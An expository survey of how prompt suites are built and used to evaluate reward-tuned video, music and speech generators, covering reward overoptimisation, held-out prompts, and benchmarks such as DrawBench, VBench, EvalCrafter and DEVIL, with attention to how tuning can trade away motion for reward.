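# Prompt suites for human evaluation of reward-tuned video, music and speech generators

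## What reward tuning is, and why the choice of test prompts matters

Text-to-video, text-to-music and text-to-speech models generate recordings from written input. They first train on a very large collection of existing recordings, which teaches them to imitate what is common, and that is often not what people enjoy. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the later stages of training, lists motion blur, static scenes and careless framing as the usual symptoms in video. Developers therefore often add a stage called reward tuning. They adjust the model until its output earns a higher reward, which is a number that a program computes as a stand-in for human preference, or until the output agrees better with a set of recorded human choices. The model before this stage is called the base model.

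To find out whether the tuning helped, developers give the base model and the tuned model the same fixed list of inputs, called a prompt suite, and ask people to compare the results. If no prompt in the suite brings out a change in the model, people will miss that change, however many of them take part. The suite therefore needs prompts that reveal what the tuning made worse while raising the reward.

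### How the generators take their input

A text-to-video model generates a video from a written description such as "a mountain lake at dawn". Most current systems start with random noise in a compressed form of the video and remove the noise in many small steps, each guided by the description. A decoder then turns the result into frames. The description specifies what should appear in the video, but the model determines the pace, camera movement and amount of action unless the writer mentions them.

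A text-to-music model takes a caption that names a genre, some instruments, a mood or an occasion. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) used rewards to tune MusicLM, a Google model that turns a caption into 30 seconds of audio. MusicLM generates a sequence of tokens, which are codes for short stretches of sound, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Other music models remove noise in steps, as video models do. Music captions leave even more open than video descriptions. *MusicRL* gives the example of "upbeat workout music", which fits a retro guitar solo as well as a technopop beat, so two listeners can reasonably disagree about whether a clip suits its caption.

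In speech, by contrast, the prompt usually has two parts, the sentence to speak and a recording, a few seconds long, of the voice to imitate. This is called zero-shot text-to-speech when the model hasn't been trained on that speaker. Both parts affect the difficulty. *VoiceTTA* (2026) addresses the trouble such models have with unusual reference recordings and unfamiliar speakers by adapting them to a new voice on the spot. A speech test can therefore use new sentences, new voices or both. The written sentence fixes the words but specifies little of the prosody, which is the pitch movement, rhythm, stress and pauses that make speech sound alive.

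### Reward tuning

Some rewards come from existing measuring tools. The speech model in the *AuK Technical Report* (2026) earns its reward in zero-shot speech for words that a speech recogniser can transcribe correctly and for a voice that resembles the reference recording. Neither term directly measures whether the sentence has a natural melody. Other rewards come from a reward model, a network that learns to predict human choices. People see two outputs, $y^+$ and $y^-$, for the same prompt $x$ and pick the first, and the network learns scores $r$ under the assumption that

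$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give an even chance, and a large gap gives near certainty.

Tuning on the reward alone would let the model drift anywhere that scores well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift. *JoyVoice* (2025), a report on a speech generator for conversations, writes it in the standard form:

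$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model under tuning and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference, usually the base model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every output the same probability and grows as the tuned model favours outputs that the reference would rarely produce. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

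Developers pursue this aim in three common ways, which *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) describes for images and video. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several outputs for a prompt, the reward scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely, often with the drift penalty included. The reward only has to produce a number, so even a speech recogniser can be used. Direct reward gradients require the reward to be a differentiable network. The developer calculates how each small change in the generator would alter the score, tracing the effect back through the noise-removal steps, and changes the generator to raise the score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It takes pairs of outputs with a recorded preference and raises the probability of the preferred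 output relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured against the base model, which takes the place of the drift penalty.

### Reward overoptimisation

A reward approximates human judgement but captures only part of it. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of image models, Yan and Cheng (2026) write that the algorithm works on a proxy built from ratings, choices and text, which loses some of what people wanted. At first, tuning tends to raise both the reward and the quality. Reward overoptimisation is the later stage, when the reward still rises but quality as people judge it falls. Many authors call this reward hacking, though some use that term for any gain in reward without a matching gain in quality.

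The founding measurements come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human judgements, so they let one large reward model play the part of the public and tuned against smaller reward models that had learned from its verdicts. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning the "public" score followed

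$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. The curve climbs, peaks and then falls, while the score from the smaller reward model goes on rising past the peak. Image generators show the same pattern: Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, describe runs in which the tuned reward kept increasing while picture quality and fit to the prompt got sharply worse.

Two obvious remedies have limited benefits. A heavier drift penalty slows the decline, but Wang and colleagues note that it can also slow the real improvement, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues it acted much like stopping early. More preference data allows more tuning before the peak, but the gains diminish. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a bound under which the useful amount of drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of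 comparisons, and their experiments with language models fit it closely. Under this bound, each doubling of the data adds the same small amount of useful drift. With either remedy, developers still have to check the result with people.

These studies treat quality as a single quantity. Video, music and speech have several qualities that can move in opposite directions, and people's overall judgement may keep improving while one of them gets worse. A model can therefore lose an important quality well before it reaches overoptimisation in the strict sense.

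### How judgements become a score

A pairwise preference is a person's judgement of which of two outputs for the same prompt is better, overall or on one named quality such as smoothness or fit to the text. The win rate is the share of these judgements that a model wins, and it depends on how ties are counted. In one comparison by Cideron and colleagues, the tuned music model won 65% of the time, tied 22.1% and lost 12.9%. They left ties out, dividing wins by wins plus losses, and reported 83%. For the same judgements, counting each tie as half a win would give 76%, and counting ties as losses would give 65%.

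The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of people's ratings of outputs, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. It indicates roughly how good the outputs are, while a win rate shows only which model is ahead. MOS is also coarser, since a listener may hear a difference between two clips and still give both a 4. Both measures can come from one sitting. For example, Cideron and colleagues had listeners rate both clips of a pair from 1 to 5 and computed the win rate from those ratings.

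Automatic scores cost far less, but they are weak evidence about a model tuned on a similar score. Yan and Cheng warn that automatic evaluators may share assumptions with the reward, in which case both can rise without any gain that users would recognise. For the same reason, *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) treats gains confined to the tuned reward as a sign of reward hacking. The paper, which studies image generators, adds evaluators not used in the tuning and a pairwise human comparison on 30 prompts. Human studies are often about this small, so the choice of each prompt matters. If only 2 of the 30 prompts could expose a given fault, losing every comparison on those two would lower a tuned model's overall win rate by less than 7 percentage points.

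### The lake and the gymnast

Suppose a developer tunes a video model on a reward that gives high scores to frames with sharp edges, no flicker and no distorted limbs. Distortions appear mostly where things move, so the easiest way for the model to raise its score is to generate less motion. The base model already tends to do this. Li and colleagues observe that video models often produce static scenes because small movements carry less risk of visible error.

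The developer compares the tuned model with the base model on two prompts. For "a mountain lake at dawn", the base model produces a slightly soft picture with drifting mist, and the tuned model produces a crisp one in which almost nothing moves. Viewers reasonably choose the crisp one, since a still lake fits the prompt. For "a gymnast does a backflip", the base model shows the flip with a smeared arm partway through, and the tuned model shows a well-rendered gymnast who bends her knees but stays on the mat. Only the gymnast prompt can reveal the loss of motion, because a backflip requires movement.

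Suppose viewers prefer the tuned model in 70% of comparisons on prompts like the lake and in 20% on prompts like the gymnast. In a suite with ninety lake prompts and ten gymnast prompts, the tuned model wins 65% of comparisons overall, and the tuning seems to have helped. With fifty of each, it wins 45%, and the tuning seems to have made the model worse, even though only the mix of prompts has changed. Reporting results separately for each category would show the difference, but only if the suite includes both categories.

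The wording of the question also matters. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) found that people who compare a clean, nearly static clip with a livelier but flawed one often choose the clean clip. Some viewers may well pick the gymnast video without the backflip when asked which is better overall, though hardly any would pick it when asked which one shows a backflip. The same preference for clean clips affects the recorded choices that developers use for DPO, and Wu and colleagues saw motion drop after tuning on them. A test that also asks for overall preference can miss this loss, because its raters may favor the same clean clips.

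### Held out from what?

If a model is tested on the same prompts used to tune it, a good result may hold only for those prompts. Developers of image, video, music and speech generators therefore often hold out some prompts for testing. But results on held-out prompts are hard to interpret without knowing how much those prompts differ from the tuning prompts. The table uses the example of a video model whose tuning prompts all described quiet landscapes, such as "a mountain lake at dawn".

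| Level | A held-out prompt | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "sunrise over an alpine lake" | whether the gain depends on particular phrases |
| New category | "a gymnast does a backflip" | whether tuning on landscapes has harmed people in motion |
| New source | a request that a user typed into a public video service | whether the gain survives a different style, length and mix of subjects |

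When one collection of prompts is split at random, the test prompts are sure to differ from the tuning prompts only in wording, because both sets come from the same sources and cover the same subjects in the same proportions. Cideron and colleagues set aside a random tenth of their captions for evaluation, but for the human comparison they used 101 prompts collected separately.

A test prompt that was held out of the generator's tuning may still have been used to train the reward model. *MusicRL* used its 300,000 user prompts to collect comparisons for the reward model and also included them in the pool of captions that it split at random, so the held-out tenth could contain captions the reward model was trained on. A reward model's scores probably match people's judgments best on prompts from its own training. It makes more errors on unfamiliar prompts, and there the tuning may have moved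 the generator away from what people prefer. Prompts used in neither the generator's tuning nor the reward model's training are therefore a harder test.

For a before-and-after comparison, it is less of a problem if the test prompts appeared in the base model's original training data. The *AuK Technical Report* describes a pool of 10,000 tuning prompts, half Chinese and half English, taken directly from the training set. If test prompts also come from that set, both the base model and the tuned model have been trained on them, so the difference between the two still reflects the tuning. Either model's output may, however, look better than it would on new prompts.

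A new prompt does not necessarily reveal what a model has lost through tuning. "A foggy harbour at dusk" could be new in wording, come from a new source and be unknown to the reward model, yet still hide the loss of motion as well as the lake prompt does. Held-out prompts help show whether gains extend beyond familiar prompts, but viewers can see a loss only if the prompt asks the model to do something that exposes it.

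## How image generators have been tested on held-out prompts

Much of the current practice began with image generators in 2022 and 2023. Their developers first wrote prompts by hand to expose known weaknesses, then collected prompts from the public to reflect what people ask for. Researchers later used both kinds of prompts to test reward-tuned models.

### Prompts written to expose weaknesses

In 2022 the standard test prompts for image generators were captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short descriptions. These captions rarely describe anything difficult to generate. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022), the Google paper that presented the generator Imagen, therefore introduced DrawBench, a list of 200 prompts in 11 categories. Eight categories each test one ability: colours, counting,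 spatial position, quoted text, long descriptions, rare words, misspelled words, and unlikely combinations such as "A panda making latte art". The other three contain difficult prompts from the paper on OpenAI's DALL-E, from an analysis of DALL-E 2 by Gary Marcus and co-authors, and from Reddit.

For each prompt, raters saw eight randomly sampled images from one model beside eight from another. They chose which set had higher quality and which better represented the caption, or could say they were indifferent. Twenty-five raters judged each category.

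Two results from the same paper show how much the choice of prompts can matter. Saharia and colleagues built versions of their model, Imagen, with two different text encoders, the part that reads the prompt. The two versions got similar automatic scores on MS-COCO, but human raters preferred one of them in all 11 categories of DrawBench. The evaluation method changed along with the prompts, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. The other comparison used human raters throughout. They chose which looked more real, an Imagen picture or the original photograph, and they chose Imagen's picture about four percentage points more often after the researchers removed captions that mention people.

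*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger set, PartiPrompts, to test Google's Parti model. Each of its roughly 1,600 English prompts has one label for its subject and one for what makes it hard. For example, "7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away" is labelled under animals and quantity. With both labels, a developer could find that tuning has made a model worse at counting but no worse at drawing animals. About a third of the prompts are basic or ask for a simple detail, and another third ask for finer detail or a particular style. The rest cover seven harder aspects, including imagination, perspective and complex sentences. A prompt gets only one label of each kind even where several would fit, so a team playing baseball at the beach counts as people and not as an outdoor scene.

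### Prompts collected from users

Prompts written by researchers cover the weaknesses they thought of, in proportions they chose. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) wanted prompts from people who had their own reasons for making a picture. They built a web application in which a user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again. They trained PickScore, a reward model, on more than half a million of these choices.

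For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts from DiffusionDB, a public database of requests that users had typed into an image generator. Trained annotators ranked several images for each prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, also called ImageReward. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) built a larger dataset, HPD v2, partly from the same database, and trained the reward model HPS v2 on it. They found the raw prompts awkward to use. About 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of an art website, and about 15% name one illustrator, Greg Rutkowski. Such words help only if they appeared in the generator's training data. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one clear sentence with fewer style words, which made the annotators' job easier but made the prompts less like what users type.

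| Prompt set | Prompts | Source | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 200 | the Imagen researchers, earlier papers, Reddit | 11 |
| PartiPrompts | about 1,600 | the Parti researchers; about 7% from earlier papers | 12 subjects and 11 kinds of difficulty |
| Pick-a-Pic test split | 500 | users of the web application, one prompt each | none |
| ImageReward test split | 466 | DiffusionDB | assigned by annotators |
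| HPD v2 test split | 400 | 300 from DiffusionDB (rewritten), 100 from MS-COCO | styles, assigned by ChatGPT |
| HPD v2 benchmark | 3,200 | DiffusionDB (rewritten) and MS-COCO | 4 styles with 800 prompts each |

The three test splits are for testing a reward model, and their prompts are held out from its training. Anyone who later tunes a generator has to keep them out of that tuning too. The test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, so they are new mainly in wording. For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, split them evenly into validation and test sets, and dropped every example with one of those prompts from the training set. But users of the application can edit a prompt at any time, so a slightly altered version of a test prompt could remain in the training set.

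HPD v2 has a different leak, because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings of HPS v2 by its accuracy on the HPD v2 test split. The 400 prompts in that split are therefore not entirely new to the reward model. Their test is stricter than the others in another respect, since it includes images from five generators that do not appear in the training data. This matters for reward tuning because a tuned generator may also produce images unlike any that the reward model learned from.

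The 3,200 benchmark prompts are for comparing generators. Wu and colleagues considered DrawBench too small to give stable results. When they scored Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open image model, with HPS v2, the standard deviation was 0.68 on DrawBench and between 0.08 and 0.20 on their own four lists. On DrawBench, the scores of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 differed by only 0.08. HPS v2 is an automatic score, and human ratings add further variation.

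### Tuned models on unseen prompts

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first tests of whether reward tuning carries over to new prompts. Its method, DDPO, treats each noise-removal step as a decision and rewards the finished image. In one experiment, the tuning prompts were the names of 45 animals, and the reward came from a network that predicts how beautiful people will find a picture. In another, the tuning prompts combined the same 45 animals with three activities. A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt.

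The tuned models then received prompts with animals, objects and activities that were not on the lists, and the effects of tuning appeared there too. The evidence is a set of sample images, which show that the effects can carry over, but not how often they do or whether people prefer the results to the base model's. Harmful effects can carry over too, for example if tuning on animals pushes every picture towards one style and that style also turns up in pictures of objects.

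Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, tuned Stable Diffusion with ImageReward as the reward and a penalty for drift from the original model. The drift of the finished image is too hard to calculate, so they penalised the sum of the drifts at each noise-removal step, which is always at least as large. They report that this method generally matched the text better and produced better images than supervised tuning on the same reward. However, Black and colleagues point out that DPOK mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, while their own work tuned on up to 398 prompts at once. Nearly every prompt is unseen for a model tuned on only one, and the model has had no variety to generalise from.

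*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) tunes models on an aesthetic score, then tests them on unseen prompts. These include prompts that DPOK had used for tuning: "A green colored rabbit" for colour, "Four wolves in the park" for count, "A cat and a dog" for composition and "A dog on the moon" for location. The paper also tests eight new animals, such as the snail and the jellyfish. Reward models that had played no part in the tuning scored the results. By these scores, the paper's own two methods transferred better than DDPO and another method that uses direct reward gradients. The scores do not show which images people would prefer.

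Human judges compared tuned models in *ImageReward*. Xu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in four ways, each with the ImageReward model as the reward. Their own method, ReFL, stops removing noise at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there, and tunes the model directly with the gradient of that image's reward. The other three methods use the reward to change the training data or its weighting. Dataset filtering labels poor images as "weird", reward weighting gives better images more influence, and RAFT repeatedly trains the model on the best-scoring of its own images.

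The test used 466 user prompts from DiffusionDB, which was also the source of ReFL's tuning prompts, and 90 prompts that other researchers designed to be challenging. Judges ranked the images for each prompt. The table gives each tuned model's win rate against the base model.

| Tuning method | 466 user prompts | 90 designed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
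| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, round 1 | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, round 2 | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, round 3 | 21.0% | 26.2% |

ReFL's gain was almost the same on both sets, so it held when the source of the prompts changed. After one round of tuning, the RAFT model was level with the base model on user prompts, and a developer who tested only those would have reported no harm. On the designed prompts, it already lost to the base model more often than it won. This early gap is uncertain because there were only 90 prompts, but after two more rounds the decline was obvious on both sets.

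Xu and colleagues attribute RAFT's decline to overfitting. They note that RAFT and reward weighting had done well in their developers' own tests, and suggest that the wider and more complex prompts from real users exposed the problems. This is plausible, but Xu and colleagues developed the winning method and ran the rival methods under their own training settings. They also say that the judging followed the same procedure as an earlier comparison in the paper, in which the researchers themselves judged only the best of ten images per prompt from each model.

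### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Better Alignment* (2025) also tested transfer to new words. It tuned image models on prompts built from templates, then generated 1,600 images from the same templates filled with words that were not on the training lists. DDPO's own test had likewise kept the sentence pattern and changed only the words. The paper's method scored higher than DDPO on an automatic measure of how well the images matched the text.

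Other recent papers focus more on what the reward fails to measure than on unfamiliar words. Kirstain and colleagues had already noticed that PickScore sometimes chose the more attractive picture over the one that fitted the prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes how tuning can exploit this kind of bias. A model tuned on HPSv3, a more recent preference reward, produced an image that scored high but violated specific requirements of its prompt. The paper reports that such rewards tend to overvalue bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. To correct for this, it scores images against explicit criteria. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes on HPS, the predecessor of HPS v2, and as a similar precaution tracks several separate measures of text match during training.

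Developers have also begun to put such checks into the reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference reward, a score for including what the prompt requests, a score that penalises unwanted additions, and a penalty for known forms of reward hacking. One of its preference models was trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, over six times the number of choices in HPD v2. But a check that becomes part of the reward loses much of its value as an independent test.

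The older prompt sets remain in use, sometimes with a different meaning of "held out". *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which predicts the taste of individual users, takes the 631 people with the most comparisons in Pick-a-Pic's training data and holds out 50 comparisons from each. This tests whether a model can predict a person's further choices, but not necessarily on new prompts, because Pick-a-Pic users often judge several pairs of images for the same prompt.

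### What the image tests take for granted

These tests treat a prompt as a set of nouns, attributes and relations. DrawBench has categories for colour, number and position, and DPOK tuned a model on prompts for a green rabbit and four wolves. A judge can check the picture for each item in such a prompt. HPD v2 goes further by having ChatGPT rewrite prompts, with an instruction to remove modifiers that "have nothing to do with the main content". In a music caption like "upbeat workout music", however, the modifiers are most of the content, and a list of items cannot cover the melody of a spoken sentence.

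A second assumption is that people can judge an output at a glance. Raters on DrawBench compared sixteen images for each prompt, which is practical because images can be viewed side by side. Sixteen 30-second music clips would take eight minutes to hear once, and by the end a listener may have forgotten the first. An image also needs to show only one moment. For the PartiPrompts prompt "a blue semi-truck and its trailer jumping over a row of motorcycles", an image of the truck in mid-air is enough, but a video has to show the truck taking off, clearing the motorcycles and landing.

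Image tests also tend to rely on damage showing in any single sample, which is reasonable for the best-known faults but not for loss of variety. *MIRA* (2025), which steers a generator towards a reward without retraining it, tells a language-model judge to look for overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and missing textures, all of which are visible in one picture. Every tuning algorithm that *Towards Better Alignment* tested reduced the diversity of the images, but a rater who sees one image from each model cannot notice this. DrawBench's sets of eight images would make the loss visible, but its two questions cover only quality and fit to the caption.

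Selecting images before the test can hide even the visible faults. By default, Yu and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt and ranked them with a separate model. If tuning spoiled half of a model's images at random, a batch of ten would contain at least one intact image more than 99.9% of the time, so a test that showed only the best of ten would almost never reveal the problem.

Most of the transfer tests also rest on the assumption that new content is the main change a tuned model has to handle. They replace a familiar animal with an unfamiliar one and check whether the gain persists. This is a sensible start for still images, because drawing a hippopotamus differs from drawing a cat. But a video prompt can be demanding without new content. "A horse stands in a field" and "a horse gallops across a field" have the same animal and setting, but only the second, like the backflip, can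 expose a loss of motion.

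## What the video prompt suites contain

Generated videos can have faults that no still image shows. A galloping horse, for example, may hardly move, move in jerks, or change colour partway through. Since 2023, researchers have built prompt suites that test for such faults, but each suite covers only some of them. Five qualities are easy to confuse, because a viewer might describe a failure in any of them as "bad motion".

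| Quality | Sample prompt | A fault the prompt can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of motion | "a horse gallops across a field" | the horse stands and sways |
| Smoothness | "a child goes back and forth on a swing" | the swing jumps from one position to the next |
| Temporal coherence | "a spotted cow walks past a fence" | the spots change shape as the cow walks |
| Physical plausibility | "a person eats a hamburger" | the hamburger is still whole after several bites |
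| Order of events | "a dog sits, then starts to run" | the dog runs from the first frame |

A video can do well on one of these and badly on another. A frozen picture of the horse is perfectly smooth and coherent because nothing in it changes. A horse that moves its legs evenly but stays in place has plenty of motion, but the motion is implausible. If the coherence score rises after tuning, the developer therefore has to check whether the model is just generating less motion.

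### VBench and its separate lists

Huang, He and colleagues (2023) divided video quality into 16 dimensions in *VBench* and prepared about 100 prompts for each. Seven dimensions concern the video on its own, including flicker, smoothness and the look of single frames. The other nine concern how well the video matches the prompt, including colour, spatial position, human action and style. The lists are short because generation was slow. CogVideo, one of the four models in the study, took more than two minutes per video.

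Most lists test a single ability. For subject consistency, meaning whether the main subject keeps its appearance, every prompt describes an animal or a vehicle doing something, because appearance tends to change when things move. The researchers chose 19 kinds of movable object from the MS-COCO photographs and paired each with a set of suitable actions. For human action, they picked 100 activities from Kinetics-400, a dataset of video clips of people, avoiding activities that overlap in meaning, and wrote prompts of the form "a person is doing something".

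Each prompt for testing flicker begins with an instruction to generate a static scene, and the researchers discarded any video that contained movement anyway. Like "a mountain lake at dawn", these prompts can't be used to detect a loss of motion.

A second group has 100 prompts for each of eight kinds of content: animals, architecture, food, humans, lifestyle, plants, scenery and vehicles. Huang and colleagues collected these from the internet, had a language model sort them, and checked the labels by hand. The categories group prompts by subject, regardless of how much motion they require. "Father and son holding hands", in the human category, needs almost no movement, while "A person slicing a vegetable", in the food category, needs a moving knife. If tuning reduced motion, the loss would affect some prompts in nearly every category but might not show in any category's average.

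### One question at a time

To check the automatic scores against people, Huang and colleagues generated five videos per prompt from each of four models. Four models form six pairs, so a list of $N$ prompts gives $N \times 5 \times 6$ comparisons, or 3,000 for a list of 100. With $m$ models and $s$ videos per prompt from each, the number is

$$N \times s \times \frac{m(m-1)}{2}.$$

A base model and its tuned version form only one pair, so the same 100 prompts would need 500 comparisons.

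Annotators judged one dimension at a time. If they called two videos equal, each model got half a win. The researchers trained them with written instructions and examples, had them recheck a fifth of each batch of 60 labels, and sent back any batch in which more than 10% were wrong. The results are closer to careful measurements than to expressions of taste, which helps a developer who wants to know exactly what has changed.

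It also creates a blind spot, because human judges can't guard against lost motion if they are told to disregard it. For subject consistency, annotators were told to judge only the main subject's appearance and to ignore flicker and the fit to the prompt. An annotator who applied these rules to the two gymnast videos from the first section should choose the gymnast who stays on the mat, because her arm never smears.

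### Why VBench measures the amount of motion

Huang and colleagues noticed that some models generate static videos even when the prompt describes movement, and that this gives them an unfair advantage on the other temporal measures. To measure smoothness, for example, a program removes every second frame, and a separate model reconstructs the missing frames from their neighbours. The score rises as the reconstructed frames get closer to the removed ones. A frozen video scores high because its frames are all the same, which makes the missing ones easy to reconstruct.

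They therefore added a dimension called dynamic degree. It relies on optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. For each video, a program averages the largest 5% of these movements, so that a small moving object still counts, and then labels the video static or not. A model's dynamic degree is the share of its videos that are not static.

| Model | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
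|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter | 89.72% | 86.24% | 91.79% |
| ModelScope | 66.39% | 89.87% | 95.79% |
| LaVie | 49.72% | 91.41% | 96.38% |
| CogVideo | 42.22% | 92.19% | 96.47% |

Among the four models, those with more motion always score lower on consistency and smoothness. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many ways besides motion. But all three measures use the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the pattern. Sharing prompts also lets anyone testing a tuned model use one set of videos to check whether consistency rose as motion fell.

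Dynamic degree has weaknesses as a test for motion collapse, the loss of motion in exchange for reward. Because it only separates static videos from the rest, a horse that slows from a gallop to a walk may still count as moving. Camera movement also counts, so a model could replace the gallop with a slow pan across a motionless horse and keep its score. The measure also matches human judgments less closely than some of the others do. Across the four models, the correlation between human and automatic win rates was 0.82 for dynamic degree and 0.998 for smoothness. Annotators found LaVie and ModelScope about equally dynamic, while the automatic measure put ModelScope clearly ahead.

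The result also depends heavily on the prompts. Huang and colleagues also measured dynamic degree on the background-consistency list, which describes scenes such as rural or indoor settings. Only 6.51% of LaVie's videos moved on that list, compared with 49.72% on the list of moving subjects. If tuning removed all motion from LaVie's videos, its dynamic degree would fall by nearly 50 points on the moving-subject list but by less than 7 on the background list. For VideoCrafter, whose videos move more often, the possible falls are about 90 and 52 points. The loss of motion that a prompt can reveal therefore depends on the base model as well as on the prompt.

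### EvalCrafter and its user prompts

For *EvalCrafter*, Liu, Cun and colleagues (2023) started by collecting more than 600,000 user prompts from the Discord servers of two video services, FullJourney and Pika. They kept about 200,000 after removing repeats and meaningless entries. About 90% of the user prompts had between 3 and 40 words, and the most common nouns suggested four subjects: humans, animals, objects and landscapes.

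GPT-4 then wrote scenes for each subject from randomly chosen attributes, such as colour or size, and checked its descriptions against those attributes. The researchers filtered the results and added some prompts from real users and from image suites, including DrawBench and DALL-Eval. The finished list has about 700 prompts, averaging 12.3 words. The researchers added 50 styles and 20 camera movements at random to 250 of them. Users' requests shaped the length and subjects of the list, but GPT-4 wrote much of the text. The prompts from image suites are also limited because their writers intended them for still pictures and had no reason to include movement.

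In an appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that 700 prompts are enough because scores level off as the number of prompts grows, other suites are of similar size, and a longer list would take too long to run. Their example of levelling off is CLIP-Score, which measures how closely the frames match the text. But they also report a correlation of only 0.06 between CLIP-Score and human ratings of text match, so a stable CLIP-Score is little evidence that the list is long enough for a test with people.

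Even with a better measure, the prompt list could produce a stable average and still miss important faults. Adding more prompts in the same proportions makes the average more precise but no more sensitive to a rare fault.

The appendix also reports a small experiment in which Liu and colleagues added, removed or swapped words and symbols in 100 random prompts, without meaning to alter what happens in the video. Most scores changed by less than 0.2 points, and the models kept their ranks. A developer whose held-out prompts are reworded tuning prompts may likewise learn little from them, though a model tuned on particular phrases could be more sensitive to those phrases.

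### When raters prefer less motion

EvalCrafter measures the average optical flow in a video and checks whether the amount of motion, large or small, matches the prompt. Liu and colleagues also asked people to rate videos from five models on a scale from 1 to 5, with separate ratings for picture quality, fit to the text, correctness of motion, consistency between frames, and overall liking.

Motion ratings fell as the amount of motion rose (correlation −0.43). Gen-2, a commercial model, ranked first for motion quality with an average flow of 0.7, a tenth of ModelScope's 6.99. The appendix attributes this to a preference for subtle movement. But large movements in 2023 videos often came with distortion, and Gen-2's frames were also among the steadiest of the models tested, so the study can't separate a preference for calm videos from a dislike of flawed ones. This matters for a tuned model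 because viewers might welcome more motion if the model can generate it cleanly.

Liu and colleagues then used linear regression to weight the automatic measures so that the final scores came as close as possible to these ratings. All three measures of motion had correlated negatively with the ratings, whereas the fitted score correlated positively, at 0.45, so the fit evidently gives higher scores to smaller movements. Another model, Floor33, matched the amount of motion in the prompt in 74% of cases, the best result of the eight models, but came last in the final score for motion quality. Gen-2 came first, although it matched the prompt in 44% of cases. An automatic score fitted to ratings like these could therefore rise when a model's videos lose motion.

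### Prompts graded by motion

*Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) addresses this problem with a suite called DEVIL. In videos from six models, scores for naturalness, smoothness, subject consistency and background consistency all fell as motion increased. Models could therefore "cheat", in the paper's word, by generating calm videos.

The suite draws on about 50,000 prompts from existing collections. GPT-4 graded each by the amount of motion it describes, from 1 for a nearly stationary video to 5 for extremely rapid and frequent change, and six people refined the grades. The final list has about 800 prompts, roughly 160 per grade. The paper grades the VBench and EvalCrafter prompts the same way and finds both heavily skewed towards low motion. This is partly by design, as VBench needs prompts about colour or spatial position that involve no movement. The skew is most harmful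 when evaluators pool all the prompts into one overall result.

DEVIL gives each generated video a motion score $S$, which combines optical flow with measures of change over longer stretches, weighted to match human ratings. It then evaluates a model in three ways. Dynamics range is the distance between the calmest and liveliest videos, leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end. Dynamics controllability is about whether prompts with a higher grade lead to videos with more motion:

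$$D_{\text{control}} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \frac{c_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{c_M}{n_M}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the number of prompts. Each prompt $i$ is paired with all $n_i$ prompts with a different grade, and $c_i$ is the number of those pairs in which the higher-graded prompt also has the video with the higher $S$. A model that ignored the prompts would score about 50%.

Dynamics-based quality divides the full range of motion scores into 12 equal intervals, averages the quality of the videos in each, and then averages the 12 results, so calm videos don't dominate the score just because there are more of them. Gen-2 scored 93.4 for quality at low motion, 45.4 at medium and 0 at high. Six of the ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0 at high motion.

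Reward tuning would affect the range and the controllability very differently. If tuning halved the motion score of every video, the range would also halve, but the controllability would not change because each pair would stay in the same order. The two measures diverge in Gen-2, which had the best controllability of the ten models, at 82.5%, but one of the narrowest ranges. Comparing the range, or just the average motion at each grade, is therefore a better way to detect motion collapse.

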